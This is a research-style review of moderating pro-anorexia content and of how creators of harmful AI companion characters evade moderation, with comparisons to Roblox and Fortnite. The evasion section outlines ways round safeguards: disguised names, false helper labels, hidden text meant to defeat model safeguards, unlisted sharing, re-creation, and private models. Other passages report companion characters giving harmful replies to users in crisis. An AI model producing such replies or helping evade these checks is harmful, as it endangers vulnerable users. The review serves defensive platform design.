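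In *Banning pro-ana websites?*, an earlier post about the same maps, Casilli compares the process to squeezing a tube of toothpaste, because closing a site pushes its users elsewhere. Some bloggers keep two or three copies of their work in case a host deletes one. The post also shows that searches for "pro-ana" fell to very little in France and the UK after peaks in 2007 and 2009. Judged by search volume, the bans would have looked like a success, although the French network was as large as ever.

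The maps are good evidence that the sites survived, but weaker evidence that censorship reshaped the network. Blogs often close because their authors lose interest, and Casilli and colleagues had no comparison group, such as French cookery blogs, to show how much turnover is normal. In those years bloggers were also moving to social networks, which the software could not map well. Tumblr and Pinterest announced their bans only weeks before the second map, so it can't show much about the bans' effects.

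### What removals cost people with eating disorders

*Conformity of Eating Disorders through Content Moderation* (Feuston, Taylor and Piper, 2020) draws on interviews with 20 adults with eating disorders who had had content removed by platforms, and on observation of posts on Instagram, Reddit and Tumblr. Some of the interviewees were in recovery and some were relapsing.

Several participants had lost posts that served as a kind of diary. One, whom the researchers call Andrea, used to post her intrusive thoughts and reread them during recovery to see how much less often she now had them. Most participants had kept no copies, so they couldn't recover posts when a platform deleted them or the whole account. Platforms also removed posts by mistake. Grace was trying to regain weight when Instagram removed a selfie because she looked too thin, which left her feeling ashamed and "unworthy to be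 seen."

Other users lost the people they talked to. After Tumblr closed Dani's blog, she became depressed because she had nobody to talk to. When Reddit banned several eating disorder forums in 2018, former members lost each other's company and an archive of advice for bad days. One wrote that they had been trying hard to recover and now felt a strong urge to relapse. Feuston and colleagues don't estimate how many members reacted this way.

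Bans rarely kept anyone off a platform. Sasha opened a new Instagram account "instantly", though she had to find her followers again. Marie said that losing an account "isn't gonna make me stop having an eating disorder." Some people did change what they posted. Sasha's new posts were milder, and another participant stopped sharing images meant to encourage thinness but kept saving them privately.

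Everyone interviewed had experienced a removal, so the study describes the harms of removal much better than its benefits. It could not include people who recovered more easily because they stopped seeing pro-ana posts. Some young people want to see less of this material. *The complexities and contradictions of online eating disorder content*, a review of 13 studies, quotes young people who felt that it was "bombarding" them. Users in recovery also complained that Instagram failed to distinguish body positivity from dieting and sent them diet recommendations.

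### Twitter, Reddit and TikTok compared

Lerman and colleagues made the broadest comparison of platforms with different rules. The journal EPJ Data Science published it in July 2025 as *Safe spaces or toxic places?* (2025). The published summary says the data run from 2019 to 2023, but the 2024 preprint shows that the periods differed greatly:

| Platform | Data | Period | How the researchers mapped communities |
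|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter | 2.6 million tweets from 557,000 users | October 2022 to March 2023 | Users who retweeted each other |
| Reddit | 178,272 posts and 218,139 comments from 46 forums | January 2019 to November 2023 | Forums that mentioned each other |
| TikTok | 14,816 videos from 6,612 users | December 2016 to April 2023 | Not mapped |

The researchers searched Twitter and TikTok for the same words about dieting, body image and eating disorders, then looked at which hashtags appeared together. Twitter had a dense group of openly pro-ana hashtags, connected to others that glorify self-harm and suicide. TikTok's eating disorder hashtags were more often about recovery. On both platforms, eating disorder hashtags were also connected to ordinary dieting hashtags, so someone looking for diet advice could come across them.

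The researchers next used software to group Twitter users into communities according to who retweeted whom, and had GPT-4 summarise 200 posts from each. Four of the ten largest communities were pro-ana and closely connected to each other but rarely retweeted anyone else. Lerman and colleagues call these four an echo chamber, a group whose members hear mostly from people who agree with them. A fifth community also discussed eating disorders but criticised the pro-ana users. On Reddit, forums about eating disorders had many links to forums about fitness, weight loss and mental health.

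In eating disorder communities on both Twitter and Reddit, posts expressed more sadness, fear and anger than posts elsewhere, and the replies expressed more love and joy. Even in pro-ana communities, people complained and others comforted them. Lerman and colleagues think this comfort helps keep people in a harmful group.

The study also scored posts for toxicity (rude and abusive language), which is a poor measure of pro-ana content. The community that criticised pro-ana users often scored high because it swore at them, while a kind message encouraging someone to keep fasting would score low. A companion platform that relied on a toxicity classifier would have the same problem, since most of the harmful replies Juneja and Lomidze found were supportive.

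### Moderation or different users

Lerman and colleagues conclude that weak moderation on Twitter let echo chambers form and that moderation on Reddit and TikTok prevented them. Another explanation is that the platforms attract different people. For example, Twitter suits anonymous users who want to talk to a small circle, while TikTok suits people willing to appear on video, who may be further along in recovery.

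The study can't easily separate these explanations. Its evidence for echo chambers comes from comparing a map of retweets on Twitter with a map of forum mentions on Reddit. A retweet usually passes on a message the user likes, but a Reddit user may mention another forum to warn people about it. A map of which Reddit users reply to each other might have shown closed circles there too. Reddit had also banned its openly pro-ana forums before the data begin, so the posts could show only what remained.

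Older studies found separate communities on other sites. *Pro-Anorexia and Pro-Recovery Photo Sharing* (Yom-Tov, Fernandez-Luque and colleagues, 2012) examined 491 users of the photo site Flickr and found that pro-anorexia and pro-recovery users each interacted mainly with their own side. Casilli and colleagues found closed clusters among French websites and blamed too much censorship, whereas Lerman and colleagues blame too little moderation. People with a stigmatised illness may form closed groups under almost any moderation rules.

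The case for moderation is stronger when it comes to the amount of pro-ana content. Branley and Covey (2017), in *Pro-ana versus Pro-recovery*, found that pro-ana posts were more common on Twitter than on Tumblr, which had banned them in 2012, and that recovery posts were more common on Tumblr. This is consistent with moderation reducing pro-ana content, although Tumblr may always have attracted different users. Lerman and colleagues also cite a 500% rise in Twitter posts mentioning self-harm between October 2021 and August 2022. A platform's usual audience is unlikely to change that fast, but Musk's policies can't explain the rise either, because it came before he took over.

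People with eating disorders don't necessarily regard the stricter platforms as safer, either. In a survey by Beat, a British eating disorder charity, 83% of respondents picked Instagram as one of the most harmful platforms and 75% picked TikTok, while Twitter was rarely mentioned. These answers probably reflect how many respondents used each app, but they also point to the role of the apps' recommendations, which Lerman and colleagues did not measure. They collected only what people posted, though they cite an audit in which TikTok showed far more toxic eating disorder videos to people with eating disorders than to others.

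The two explanations can both be true. If Reddit bans a forum and its members move to Twitter, Reddit's moderation has changed who uses Twitter. Reddit would look better and Twitter worse, even if the same people were posting the same things. To find out whether this happened, researchers would need to follow the same users across platforms before and after a ban.

For now, it is reasonable to believe that enforcing a platform's rules makes open pro-ana content rarer there. The claim that weak moderation creates echo chambers has much less support.

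### Bans, warnings, redirection and community norms

Bans work best on material that a newcomer might find by chance. They do little to change people who are already involved, who can alter a spelling, open another account or move to another site. Bans do the most damage when they remove a whole forum, because the support members gave each other disappears along with the harmful posts.

Reddit has a milder measure called quarantine, which keeps a forum open but puts a warning screen in front of it and leaves it out of search results and general feeds. Morgan, who moderated a quarantined forum, told Feuston and colleagues that hundreds of people used to join every few weeks and that new subscriptions almost stopped after the quarantine. This is only one forum, but it suggests that quarantine can keep newcomers out while letting existing members keep their archive and friends. Members also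 posted less because they felt watched and feared a ban.

Redirection means answering a search for pro-ana content with an offer of help. The Georgia Tech team preferred this to banning hashtags, and suggested Instagram could also offer recovery-related search terms. They tested neither idea in their study. Tumblr's notice was easy to scroll past, and people who have seen the same helpline many times may resent it. Marie felt the message was "Now please go away". A notice may still help someone who has never sought treatment, and it is only a small inconvenience to other users.

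Researchers can test redirection with randomised trials. Yom-Tov, Brunstein-Klomek and colleagues (2018) ran one on the search engine Bing, described in *Inducing Behavioral Change in Seekers of Pro-Anorexia Content Using Internet Advertisements*. They showed adverts to some people who searched for pro-ana content and tested whether the adverts changed their later searches. Social networks could test their support notices in the same way.

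Community norms are rules that members enforce themselves. Rose, who was in recovery, could use an eating disorder community on Twitter because members put warnings above posts about food or weight, which let her scroll past them. Some independent forums keep recovery and pro-ana discussions in separate sections. These norms let people at different stages of illness share a space, but they depend on active moderators and willing members. A pro-ana post can also still harm someone who chooses to read it despite a warning.

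Pressure from a platform can also distort these norms. Some communities share advice that helps people limit the physical damage when they aren't ready to recover. Moderators of one Reddit forum began restricting this advice, partly because they feared Reddit would close the forum.

The evidence best supports keeping pro-ana content out of search and recommendations, removing the clearest promotion, and letting people talk about being ill. This combination would have spared Grace's selfie and Andrea's diary while still protecting most newcomers.

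### What carries over to characters

A companion platform can expect creators to get around banned words, as Instagram's users did. It should also check every searchable field, because Instagram blocked words as hashtags but left them searchable in profiles. A reassuring disclaimer in a character's description is no more trustworthy than one in an Instagram biography.

Newcomers and committed users probably differ here too, so demoting Maren would do little for the people already chatting with her. They may have told her things they have told nobody else. Andrea's experience is a good reason to let them keep their own messages if the platform removes Maren, even if it hides her replies.

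Grace's experience also applies to Theo, the older brother who has recovered from an eating disorder. A classifier trained on past removals may treat any mention of the illness as promotion, which would often hurt people who are trying to get better.

Other lessons don't carry over, because users don't need a community to talk to a character. Members of pro-ana groups look for partners to restrict food with, and some ask to be insulted so that they won't eat. They have to find a willing person and wait for a reply. A coach or buddy character can fill the same role at any hour and adapts to what the individual user says. Another person may also hesitate. One Tumblr user told readers they felt guilty about their blog and feared harming "some other kid". A character has no comparable restraint unless the platform builds one in.

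A private chat also has no bystanders to add a warning, argue with Maren or notice that a regular user has become very ill. Community norms can still influence what creators publish, for instance through labels, but they can't govern the conversation. Outside researchers can't see the chat either, so they could not map Maren's users as Casilli and colleagues mapped websites.

Users may find a replacement more easily for a removed character than for a closed forum. When Reddit closed a forum, its members had to find each other again, and some never did. A Maren user can switch to another character alone and within minutes. But a character doesn't recruit people as a group of friends can. It reaches new users through the platform's recommendations or through people who share its link, and some of those people may belong to the older pro-ana communities on X, whose accounts Graphika studied.

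On Instagram, a pro-ana post was usually written by someone who was ill, so removing it silenced that person. Maren's replies come from the platform's own model, so the platform can block or replace them without deleting anything the user wrote. This is the biggest difference between the two cases, and it lets the platform be much stricter with what characters say than Instagram could reasonably be with its users, and more lenient with users who describe their illness in a chat.

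## How creators evade moderation

A creator who expects moderators to reject a character can disguise its name, give it a harmless label, hide the harmful text, share it only by link, republish it after removal or move it to another platform. These methods exploit different parts of the system, so no single defence stops them all. Many creators of harmful characters don't try to evade moderation, though, because they mean no harm.

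### The communities that exchange advice

Graphika provides the most detailed account of evasion. Its analysts studied both the characters and the places where creators exchange advice. They collected the 20,000 most popular posts from each of eight Reddit forums about character chatbots, covering August 2024 to January 2025. They also read archived threads from the anonymous message board 4chan, public servers on the chat app Discord, and posts from their map of X users interested in eating disorders and self-harm.

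Researchers found two quite different groups of creators. People interested in eating disorders and self-harm had networks on X and Tumblr long before chatbots became popular, and they adopted characters early. Some posted guides to making a coach character, and they mainly discussed Character.AI. Creators of erotic characters came together through a shared interest in the technology itself, mostly on 4chan, Discord and Reddit, and put more effort into defeating safeguards. They ranked models, held weekly contests and traded access to commercial models.

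Many of the techniques that Graphika describes come from the erotic group. Graphika's analysts say most of them would work for any kind of character. That is plausible, but it is weak evidence that people who make pro-ana characters use them all.

The analysts could establish little about scale. They counted eight services on 4chan that offered access to commercial models, but did not estimate how many people make or use pro-ana characters. Two of the five main themes in the Reddit posts were platforms with fewer restrictions and ways around filters. But those themes were almost bound to appear, because two of the eight Reddit forums, judging by their names, are for people who have left Character.AI or want it without a filter.

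Graphika thinks it "likely" (a 55% to 80% probability on its scale) that role-play about eating disorders and self-harm meets a social need, because members of these communities often say they joined to feel less alone. Characters that act as harsh coaches are instead used to enforce discipline. Neither motive is evidence that a typical creator wants to hurt strangers.

In CyberScoop's *Anorexia coaches, self-harm buddies and sexualized minors*, analyst Daniel Siegel describes many of the companies behind these platforms as small startups still working out how to handle abuse, with varying incentives to moderate. This may explain why some platforms are easier to evade than others.

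### Six types of evasion

| Evasion | Main defence | What the platform needs to see | What it may wrongly flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altered wording | Judge the whole record | Every field and the picture | Recovery content that avoids crude filters |
| Harmless label | Sample conversations | Replies to users who mention food or self-harm | Sincere support characters |
| Harmful text outside the reviewed fields | Check everything the model receives | The full prompt, after every edit | Dark fiction with a long backstory |
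| Unlisted sharing | Watch where links appear | Public posts and the source of visits | Characters shared with friends or recovery groups |
| Re-creation after removal | Match text and link accounts | Removed records and account data | Corrected characters and people who share a device |
| Moving elsewhere | Share signals between platforms | Fingerprints of removed records | Fiction that only some platforms ban |

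### Disguised names and harmless labels

Creators can evade a character platform's blocklist by altering their wording, as easily as users evaded Instagram's hashtag bans. Graphika saw creators change the spelling of a character's name and rely on the picture to show who it was. A language model that considers the picture and text together could also identify the character.

Creators can only disguise a harmful character so far, because the intended audience still has to recognise it. Moderators can learn new disguises by checking what people searched for just before they opened a character already known to be harmful. This won't catch everything, since some people find characters through catalogues on other sites and never use the platform's search. An altered spelling should prompt a review but not count as proof, since some recovery content uses altered spellings too.

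A false label is harder to detect because a character that only pretends to help with recovery can have the same record as Theo, the supportive older brother. Lee and Joseph found characters that claim to be therapists and invite users to discuss self-harm, but they could not tell which ones were helpful because they studied how people create characters, not how they use them. Erin McAweeney, Graphika's director of intelligence, told Teen Vogue that searches for these topics also turned up characters that discouraged harmful behaviour or suggested alternatives. Banning the labels would remove those characters too.

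Sampling conversations can distinguish false helpers from genuine ones, but random samples are inefficient. Suppose one in ten of a false helper's chats involves food, and half of those contain a harmful reply. A moderator who reads 20 chats at random has a 36% chance of seeing no harmful reply. Reading five chats in which the user mentioned food reduces that chance to about 3%.

Each chat should be judged by its worst reply, because otherwise a helper character could talk someone out of calling a helpline and still pass by being kind afterwards. Liao and colleagues gave this rule to the model that judged their test dialogues, so a later safe reply did not cancel an earlier unsafe one.

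The main drawback of sampling chats is the loss of privacy, because it picks out the ones in which people confide about an illness. A platform can first test a character with simulated users, and look at real conversations only if it does worse than a plain character on the same model.

### Text outside the reviewed fields

A creator can keep a character's public profile clean and put harmful instructions elsewhere. Graphika found that some character records, and some settings that users load alongside them, contained text designed to defeat models' safeguards. Some records also linked to outside pages that listed more characters.

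The best defence is to check the finished prompt as well as the creation form. Anything in a character's record that influences a reply has to reach the model, so the platform can inspect it even if other users can't. Kieserman and colleagues often found one record defining a whole family or classroom, and in those cases the check should cover every character.

Checking a character only at publication would miss later edits. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), a paper on developing character models for a live service, describes classifiers that run when creators make or update a character, during chats, and on samples of user traffic. If a new character breaks any required rule, the system rejects it automatically. People review ambiguous cases and characters that users report.

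That design leaves few gaps, but automatic rejection is risky when harmful characters are rare, because even an accurate classifier may flag mostly harmless ones. Writers of dark fiction would probably be affected most. A long character definition gives a classifier more cruelty to detect, even if all of it was committed by a villain in the character's past.

The prompt also includes text the user wrote. If Jo, who chats with Bram the Clockmaker, mentions an eating disorder in her persona, the platform should take more care with Bram's replies, but it should not count her words against Bram's creator or treat her as a rule-breaker.

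### Links, copies and new accounts

Making a character unlisted hides it from journalists and from strangers who might report it, but not from the platform's automatic checks. The platform can also look for links to its characters in public posts, as Graphika's analysts did on X, and check which sites send visitors to an unlisted character.

Most link sharing is innocent. Blake and colleagues report that young people use TikTok to share characters they have made and funny conversations. Even a link in an eating disorder forum may lead to a character that supports recovery, so a link there should only move the character up the review queue. Monitoring these forums may also make their members post less, as happened in Reddit's quarantined forum. A platform can reduce this problem by recording which characters people link to but not who posted the links.

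When a creator republishes a removed character, text matching can find close copies. If the creator has thoroughly rewritten the character, the platform may need to link the new account to the old one, for example through a shared device or payment method. This can wrongly connect siblings who share a tablet or students on a school network, so a link between accounts is a reason to review the new character but not to ban its creator.

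Linking a creator's accounts also fails when someone else remakes a removed character. Graphika found skilled creators who accept requests for custom characters or let their followers vote on what to make next. Fans of a removed character could ask one of them for a new version, and nothing about that creator's account would connect it to the original creator's.

### Characters that turn harmful by accident

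Harmful replies from a character are not evidence that its creator evaded moderation. *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (2026) tested Replika and three Character.AI characters (a bully, a friend and a therapist) with different kinds of users at two stages of a crisis. The researchers ran ten trials of each combination and counted a trial as high-intensity harm if it contained at least five warning signs from their list.

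| Stage of the crisis | Trials with high-intensity harm, across all combinations |
|---|---|
| Ideation | 30% to 100% |
| Planning | 70% to 100% |

For two of the users, a young man and an elderly widow, all four companions had a 100% rate of harmful content at the planning stage. With only ten trials, the true rate could be as low as about 70%. The measure also doesn't cover whether a companion recognised the crisis or offered adequate support. Even so, giving the friend and the therapist kind personas was clearly not enough to make them safe.

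The neutral characters that Juneja and Lomidze tested had no harmful instructions but also produced harmful replies. When a simulated user expressed a harmful belief and the character responded supportively, the reply was harmful 34.6% of the time.

An explicit instruction to encourage harm, especially in disguised wording, would be better evidence of intent, as would republishing a character unchanged after a clear warning. Without such evidence, the platform should assume the harm was accidental.

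Intent should affect what happens to the creator more than what happens to the character. If someone writes a controlling boyfriend for a romance and the character starts telling users not to eat, the platform has to stop those replies whatever the creator intended. But the creator needs an explanation and a chance to edit the character rather than a penalty for evasion.

Advising creators as they write could prevent some of these cases. *Principles of Safe AI Companions for Youth* (2025), which draws on the views of parents and experts, proposes templates and warnings that steer creators away from making secrecy or coercion seem normal. These would help a careless romance writer but do little about Maren, the running coach, whose creator wrote the harmful instructions deliberately. A very specific warning might even show that creator which lines to disguise.

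### Moving to other platforms and private models

A character is easy to move because its record is mostly text. Graphika describes standard files that hold a character's personality and background and that users can load into other chat programs. Some people run these programs with a model on their own computer, where no platform checks the record, filters the chat or receives reports.

Downloadable models can produce harmful replies. *Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions* attributes almost all of a group of 4,583 replies that enabled eating disorders to three such models: 58% to a Sao10K model, 29% to Meta's Llama and 13% to Google's Gemma. Those shares leave almost no replies for GPT-5, but the same study attributes 32% of the 1,952 replies in one part of the group to it. The two breakdowns can't both be right, so neither is a good guide to which model is worst.

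It is unclear how many people switch platforms after one tightens its rules. Graphika documents recommendations for less restricted platforms but does not track whether anyone followed them. One person in the self-harm community on X described another service as "darker" than Character.AI. Still, the eating disorder and self-harm communities mostly discussed Character.AI, although it had more safeguards than some rivals. Running a private model takes some skill, and a teenager who casually searches for a coach may not bother. Moderation on a large platform can therefore protect many people even if the most determined users leave.

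Platforms could share fingerprints of the characters they remove, so that other platforms could recognise copies without receiving users' names. Tools such as PhotoDNA already do this for child abuse images, and Chub AI told eSafety that it used a detector from the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare on some of its models.

Fiction about self-harm is harder to moderate across platforms because their rules differ. JanitorAI allows some stories that a stricter platform might remove, as long as they carry a warning label. If every platform automatically rejected whatever another had removed, one moderator's mistake could block a harmless character everywhere. Platforms should therefore share the reason for a removal along with the character's fingerprint, and use a match only to start their own review.

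Platforms can most reliably stop creators from evading moderation by not letting them make characters. After China introduced rules for companion apps in July 2026, ByteDance and Alibaba disabled customised characters on their apps, according to The Express Tribune's *Apple pulls MiniMax AI chatbot from App Store over child safety concerns* (2026). The crackdown caused a widespread backlash from users attached to their characters. Disabling all customised characters would also remove the harmless ones.

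### Companies outside the platform

Once a character leaves a platform, other companies may still be able to act, depending on which services it needs.

A model provider has the most control when the model runs on its own servers, because it can filter messages or close the customer's account. Graphika found people on 4chan reselling access to models, which breaks commercial providers' terms. Users there had a tool for checking whether access still worked, which suggests that access often stopped working.

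Providers have much less control over models that other people have modified and released. The companies that answered eSafety used very different mixtures:

| Company | Its own models | Commercial models | Models modified by a community |
|---|---|---|---|
| Character.AI | 33% | 52% | 15% |
| Chai | 44% | 55% | None |
| Nomi | 17% | 67% | 17% |
| Chub AI | None | None | 100% |

These are shares of the models each company used between July and September 2025, not of its chats, and rounding affects some totals. For Chub AI, the original developers probably could not have switched anything off. eSafety says a platform that uses someone else's model is still responsible for filtering users' messages and the model's replies.

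An app store can remove a whole app, but people may still be able to get it elsewhere. In November 2026, Apple removed the character app Talkie worldwide after journalists asked about sexual and abusive messages to children. Prokerala's *Apple removes AI chatbot Talkie from App Store over sexual content concerns* (2026) reports that Apple gave sexual content as the reason, so this is not an example of action over self-harm. At the time, Talkie was still on Google Play, where it had more than 50 million downloads, and it also had a website. The Express Tribune reports about 11 million monthly users across the app and website, most of whom had presumably done nothing wrong.

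App stores can also restrict who downloads an app. Apple announced stricter age checks for adult-rated apps in Australia in February 2026.

Companies that host models can sometimes block individual exchanges. Chai told eSafety that the partner hosting one of its models blocks some harmful ones. Companies that host websites may store only a guide or a list of characters, and removing that page would not stop a chat on another service.

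Payment firms have influence only when money passes through them. They could pressure a platform that sells subscriptions, but at least one seller that Graphika found bypassed card companies by taking cryptocurrency for access to commercial models. Payment firms also have no control over someone who runs a free model at home.

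## What moderating user-generated games showed

Companies that host user-made games faced many of these problems before companion platforms did. Roblox users build and publish games for other people, many of them children, and a game may look harmless until someone plays it. Roblox now limits who can publish to children and monitors games while people play them. Some of its methods would suit AI characters, but there is little evidence of how well they work against content that promotes self-harm.

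### Why a game resembles a character

A Roblox creator combines 3D models, pictures, sounds and text, and writes scripts that control what happens during play. Roblox's software then runs the game. Similarly, the creator of an AI character supplies its parts and instructions, and the platform's model generates its replies.

A moderator can approve every part of a user-made game or AI character and still miss the harm the parts create together. *The Ecology of Harmful Design* (Kou, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) describes how creators can combine individually acceptable objects into a scene that imitates a concentration camp.

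Other harm depends on what the players do. In a hypothetical game called Harbour Bench, people who feel low can sit and talk on a rainy pier. The game's files contain a bench, the sound of rain and a welcome sign. Players could comfort each other one evening and urge someone to hurt himself the next, without any change to the files.

### From upload to removal on Roblox

According to Roblox's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026), automatic tools check a game whenever its creator publishes or updates it, and people review what the tools flag. The tools examine images of 3D objects taken from several angles. They check text against keyword lists and hashes of material that Roblox has already removed. Harbour Bench would pass these checks.

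The creator also fills in a questionnaire about the most extreme content that players could encounter. Roblox's *Important Updates* estimates that this usually takes less than five minutes. The answers determine the game's label, as Roblox's *Content maturity and compliance* explains:

| Label | Examples of what the game may contain | Youngest players |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Occasional mild violence | 5, after extra checks |
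| Mild | Repeated mild violence, mildly scary scenes | 5, after extra checks |
| Moderate | Moderate violence, a little realistic blood | 9, after extra checks |
| Restricted | Strong violence, romance, alcohol, strong language | 18, with proof of age |

The questionnaire has no section on suicide, self-harm or eating disorders. Roblox's rules cover suicide and self-injury separately, so the company may see no point in rating content that it would remove. The nearest category for Harbour Bench is "social hangout", which includes "supportive places like sad rooms". Roblox limits hangouts to players aged 16 and over, and limits hangouts with private spaces such as bedrooms to adults. The age limit keeps players under 16 out of Harbour Bench but does not apply to games that are mainly role-play, even if players act out the same conversations.

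Creators used to have less reason to answer the questionnaire. Under an earlier version of the rules, in Roblox's *Content Maturity*, the company treated an unlabeled game as Moderate. Since the end of September 2025, nobody has been able to play an unrated game until its creator completes the questionnaire.

Roblox's moderators may compare the answers with the game. If they find a mistake, they tell the creator and can remove the label, which makes the game unplayable. Creators who repeatedly give wrong answers risk losing the game or their account, but they can appeal.

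Roblox also monitors games while people play them. Its software examines avatars, text and objects together, and closes about 5,000 sessions (running copies of a game) a day, according to VOI's *Strengthen Content Moderation System with AI, Roblox Closes 5,000 Problematic Servers*. Roblox could therefore close the copy of Harbour Bench where the cruel evening took place and leave other copies open. The figure does not show how many harmful sessions the software missed or how many harmless ones it closed.

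Players can report what the software misses. They can capture a whole scene, including the ID numbers of its avatars and objects, and highlight the problem. In July 2026, Roblox (2026) promised an inbox where players could follow all their reports, including those that led to no action. A companion platform could offer a similar inbox to people who report characters.

### Earning access to younger players

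In 2026 Roblox began to require more from creators who want to reach children. The documentation from Roblox sets these conditions:

| | Players aged 16 and over | Players under 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Creator's age or identity | Facial age estimate, phone number or government ID | Government ID or a linked parent's account |
| Two-step login | Optional | Required |
| Payment | None | Refundable fee, or a subscription held for two months |
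| Trial and safety review | None | Required |

During the trial, only players aged 16 and over can open the game. Roblox reviews the game and the moderation reports from real sessions. The game must also attract 500 different "highly engaged" players within 60 days. To count, a player needs an established account, enough time in the game and a recent purchase somewhere on Roblox, which makes faking an audience expensive.

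Roblox says the fee is 1,000 Robux, the platform's currency. That is about $10 at the rate of one cent per Robux given in *Harmful Design in the Metaverse and How to Mitigate it* (Kou and Gui, 2023). Roblox keeps the fee if it permanently removes the game for a severe violation. A creator can skip the wait for 500 players by paying a refundable 100,000 Robux, or about $1,000, but the game must still meet the same safety standards.

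Younger users can now open about 30,000 games, according to Outlook Respawn. Kou and Gui put the whole catalogue at 24 million several years ago, so children can reach only a tiny part of it, although many of the other games probably have no players. The system also depends on knowing players' ages, but only 57% of daily users worldwide had completed an age check.

### Review before release in Fortnite

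Fortnite's owner, Epic Games, relies more on review before release than Roblox does. Epic reviews creators' games, which it calls islands, before publishing them to other players. On Roblox, a game for players aged 16 and over can open after automatic checks and a questionnaire. It gets a fuller review only if the creator wants a younger audience.

Epic's approach protects the first players better than Roblox's, because a reviewer could reject a game that openly glorified suicide before anyone else saw it. Roblox's trial lets reviewers see what happened when hundreds of people played, which Epic's reviewers can't. That evidence would matter more for Harbour Bench, because the game looks kind when nobody is playing it.

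Neither kind of review can establish what an AI character inside a game will say. Epic has a separate option for reporting AI behaviour, which suggests that it expects some problems to appear after release.

### How creators make harmful games

Yubo Kou and Xinning Gui, researchers at Pennsylvania State University, have studied harmful Roblox games since the early 2020s. For their 2023 paper, they searched a large Roblox forum on Reddit for posts from 2022 about harm, and analysed 54 threads with 4,618 comments. They identified four types of harmful design:

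- games that pressure players to spend money, for instance through gambling-like prizes
- social spaces that expose children to sexual or abusive behaviour
- drawing tools, booths and clothing that let players display offensive material
- settings that promote extremist ideas or make violence and abuse graphic

None of the four is about suicide or self-harm, although "suicide" was one of the search terms. This does not show that such games were rare, because Kou and Gui were looking for types of harm in one forum, and people who sought out a self-harm game might not have discussed it there.

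They argue that platforms need "design moderation", which combines checks on the finished parts of a game with rules and incentives that influence how people build it. A content filter can find an offensive word on a sign, but it may take a person to recognise that a game rewards players for humiliating each other. It may also take a person to recognise the harm in Maren, the running coach.

Kou, Zhou and colleagues then studied creators, analysing 285 threads with 11,378 comments posted between September 2019 and August 2022 on a forum for Roblox developers. Some creators asked how much blood Roblox would accept, and others discussed how to get around its moderators. *Harmful Design in User-Generated Games and its Ethical and Governance Challenges* describes a similar community whose members brainstormed risky games together, tested the limits of the rules and shared ways to avoid enforcement.

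Other creators caused harm by accident. Some used free models from strangers that contained hidden scripts, and one developer found such a script moving players around at random. A father complained that Roblox had banned his daughter, a beginner, for a scam she did not know she had made. Another creator reported a seven-day ban for uploading the sound of crickets, which Roblox had apparently classified as discriminatory. Song, Hernandez and colleagues interviewed 20 creators for *Digital Risks and Coping Practices among Roblox Game Creators* and counted the platform among the risks creators face.

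These are mostly creators' own accounts, and Roblox may have had reasons they left out. The accounts still support explaining a decision before punishing someone, especially when the creator may be a child. Character creators can also copy a template without understanding all of it, so a harmful line in a definition is not always deliberate.

### Games that came back

The best-documented cases of banned games returning involve sexual content. Users quoted by Kou and Gui said Roblox often removed these games within minutes, but creators brought them back from new accounts and admitted only people they had invited through another app. Invited players had little reason to report a game they had chosen to join. One user said such a game stayed online until someone leaked it.

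Developers in the 2024 study described a second group of hidden games, which involved Nazi role-play and which people found through invitations or by chance. They did not establish whether Roblox had removed these games before.

Creators can bring back a game quickly because they can reuse the code. Kou and Gui quote a user who saw dozens of games themed on a new film within an hour of the film's release. Those creators wanted money and were not avoiding a ban, but a banned creator could change a game's name and appearance just as fast.

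All these reports predate Roblox's current identity checks. The checks should make it harder for a banned creator to reach children again, since a new account would need another ID. They do less for players aged 16 and over, because a creator can reach them from a two-day-old account without showing ID.

### What Roblox's figures leave out

In its report for 2025, Roblox counts the measures it took in the European Union on its own initiative, such as removing content or suspending an account:

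| Reason | Measures |
|---|---|
| Scams and fraud | 318,274 |
| Violence | 81,892 |
| Protection of minors | 3,417 |
| Self-harm | 34 |
| Other breaches of Roblox's terms | 1,150,178 |
| All reasons, including those not listed here | 2,563,531 |

Roblox took 34 measures against self-harm content, about one in every 75,000 measures overall. It removed content in 20 cases, suspended an account in 12 and closed an account in two. Such content may be rare on Roblox, or the company's tools may miss most of it. Roblox may also have counted some of it among the "other" breaches, which make up 45% of the total.

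The table leaves out all the actions Roblox took in response to users' reports, and there may be many of them. EU users filed 2.76 million appeals against account suspensions and closures, more than four times the 599,248 in the table. Some people may have appealed twice or appealed an older decision, but much of the difference probably comes from actions the table excludes.

The report also does not count games separately, so the 20 removals could be 20 games, 20 pictures or 20 lines of text. It does not include how many people saw the content before it was removed.

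The appeals give some idea of Roblox's mistakes. When users appealed a removal, Roblox reversed its decision at least partly in 32% of cases, or about 120,000 decisions. The error rate across all removals is probably lower, since people are more likely to appeal when they think they have a good case.

### What US officials allege

Arkansas sued Roblox and the chat app Discord in June 2026, accusing them of putting children at risk, and both companies disputed the allegations (Vrbin, 2026, *Arkansas sues Roblox and Discord, accusing platforms of putting children at risk*). Ohio sued Roblox in August, claiming that the company misled investors about child safety and cost the state's pension funds $21.5 million (Scripps News, 2026, *Ohio sues gaming giant Roblox on behalf of pensioners who've lost $21.5M*). Los Angeles County has also sued Roblox, which denies the allegations and says it will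 defend the case (Outlook Respawn).

US officials are also seeking more information from Roblox. Arizona's attorney general has asked a court to make the company comply with a child-safety investigation (Arizona Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Mayes Asks Court to Compel Roblox to Comply*). In August, US senators Hawley and Durbin (2026) sent Roblox a request for documents, which they defined to include moderation logs and records of users' reports. Those records could provide some of the information missing from the EU figures.

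Roblox says in its EU report that no system is perfect, that it employs thousands of human moderators and that it released dozens of safety improvements in 2025. The lawsuits against Roblox, as reported, concern child safety in general, so even a ruling against the company might reveal little about games that promote self-harm.

### Tools that would suit characters

A companion platform could adapt Roblox's questionnaire to ask creators whether a character comments on the user's body or eating, talks about suicide, or offers support with an illness. If Maren's creator answered honestly, the platform would hold the character for review. If the creator answered no, a moderator who found the instructions in Maren's definition would have good evidence that the creator had lied.

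A creator's answers should cover only what the creator wrote. Similarly, Roblox's labels don't cover clothing and other items that players bring into a game. Bram the Clockmaker's creator could truthfully say that Bram never mentions food, but the model playing Bram might still praise a user for fasting. The platform would have to use test conversations to check what the model adds.

Roblox's rule that unlabeled games can't have players gives creators a better reason to label their work than JanitorAI's practice of correcting missing labels. Roblox's rule would be too strict for private characters, whose creators are their only users, but it makes sense for any character that appears in search.

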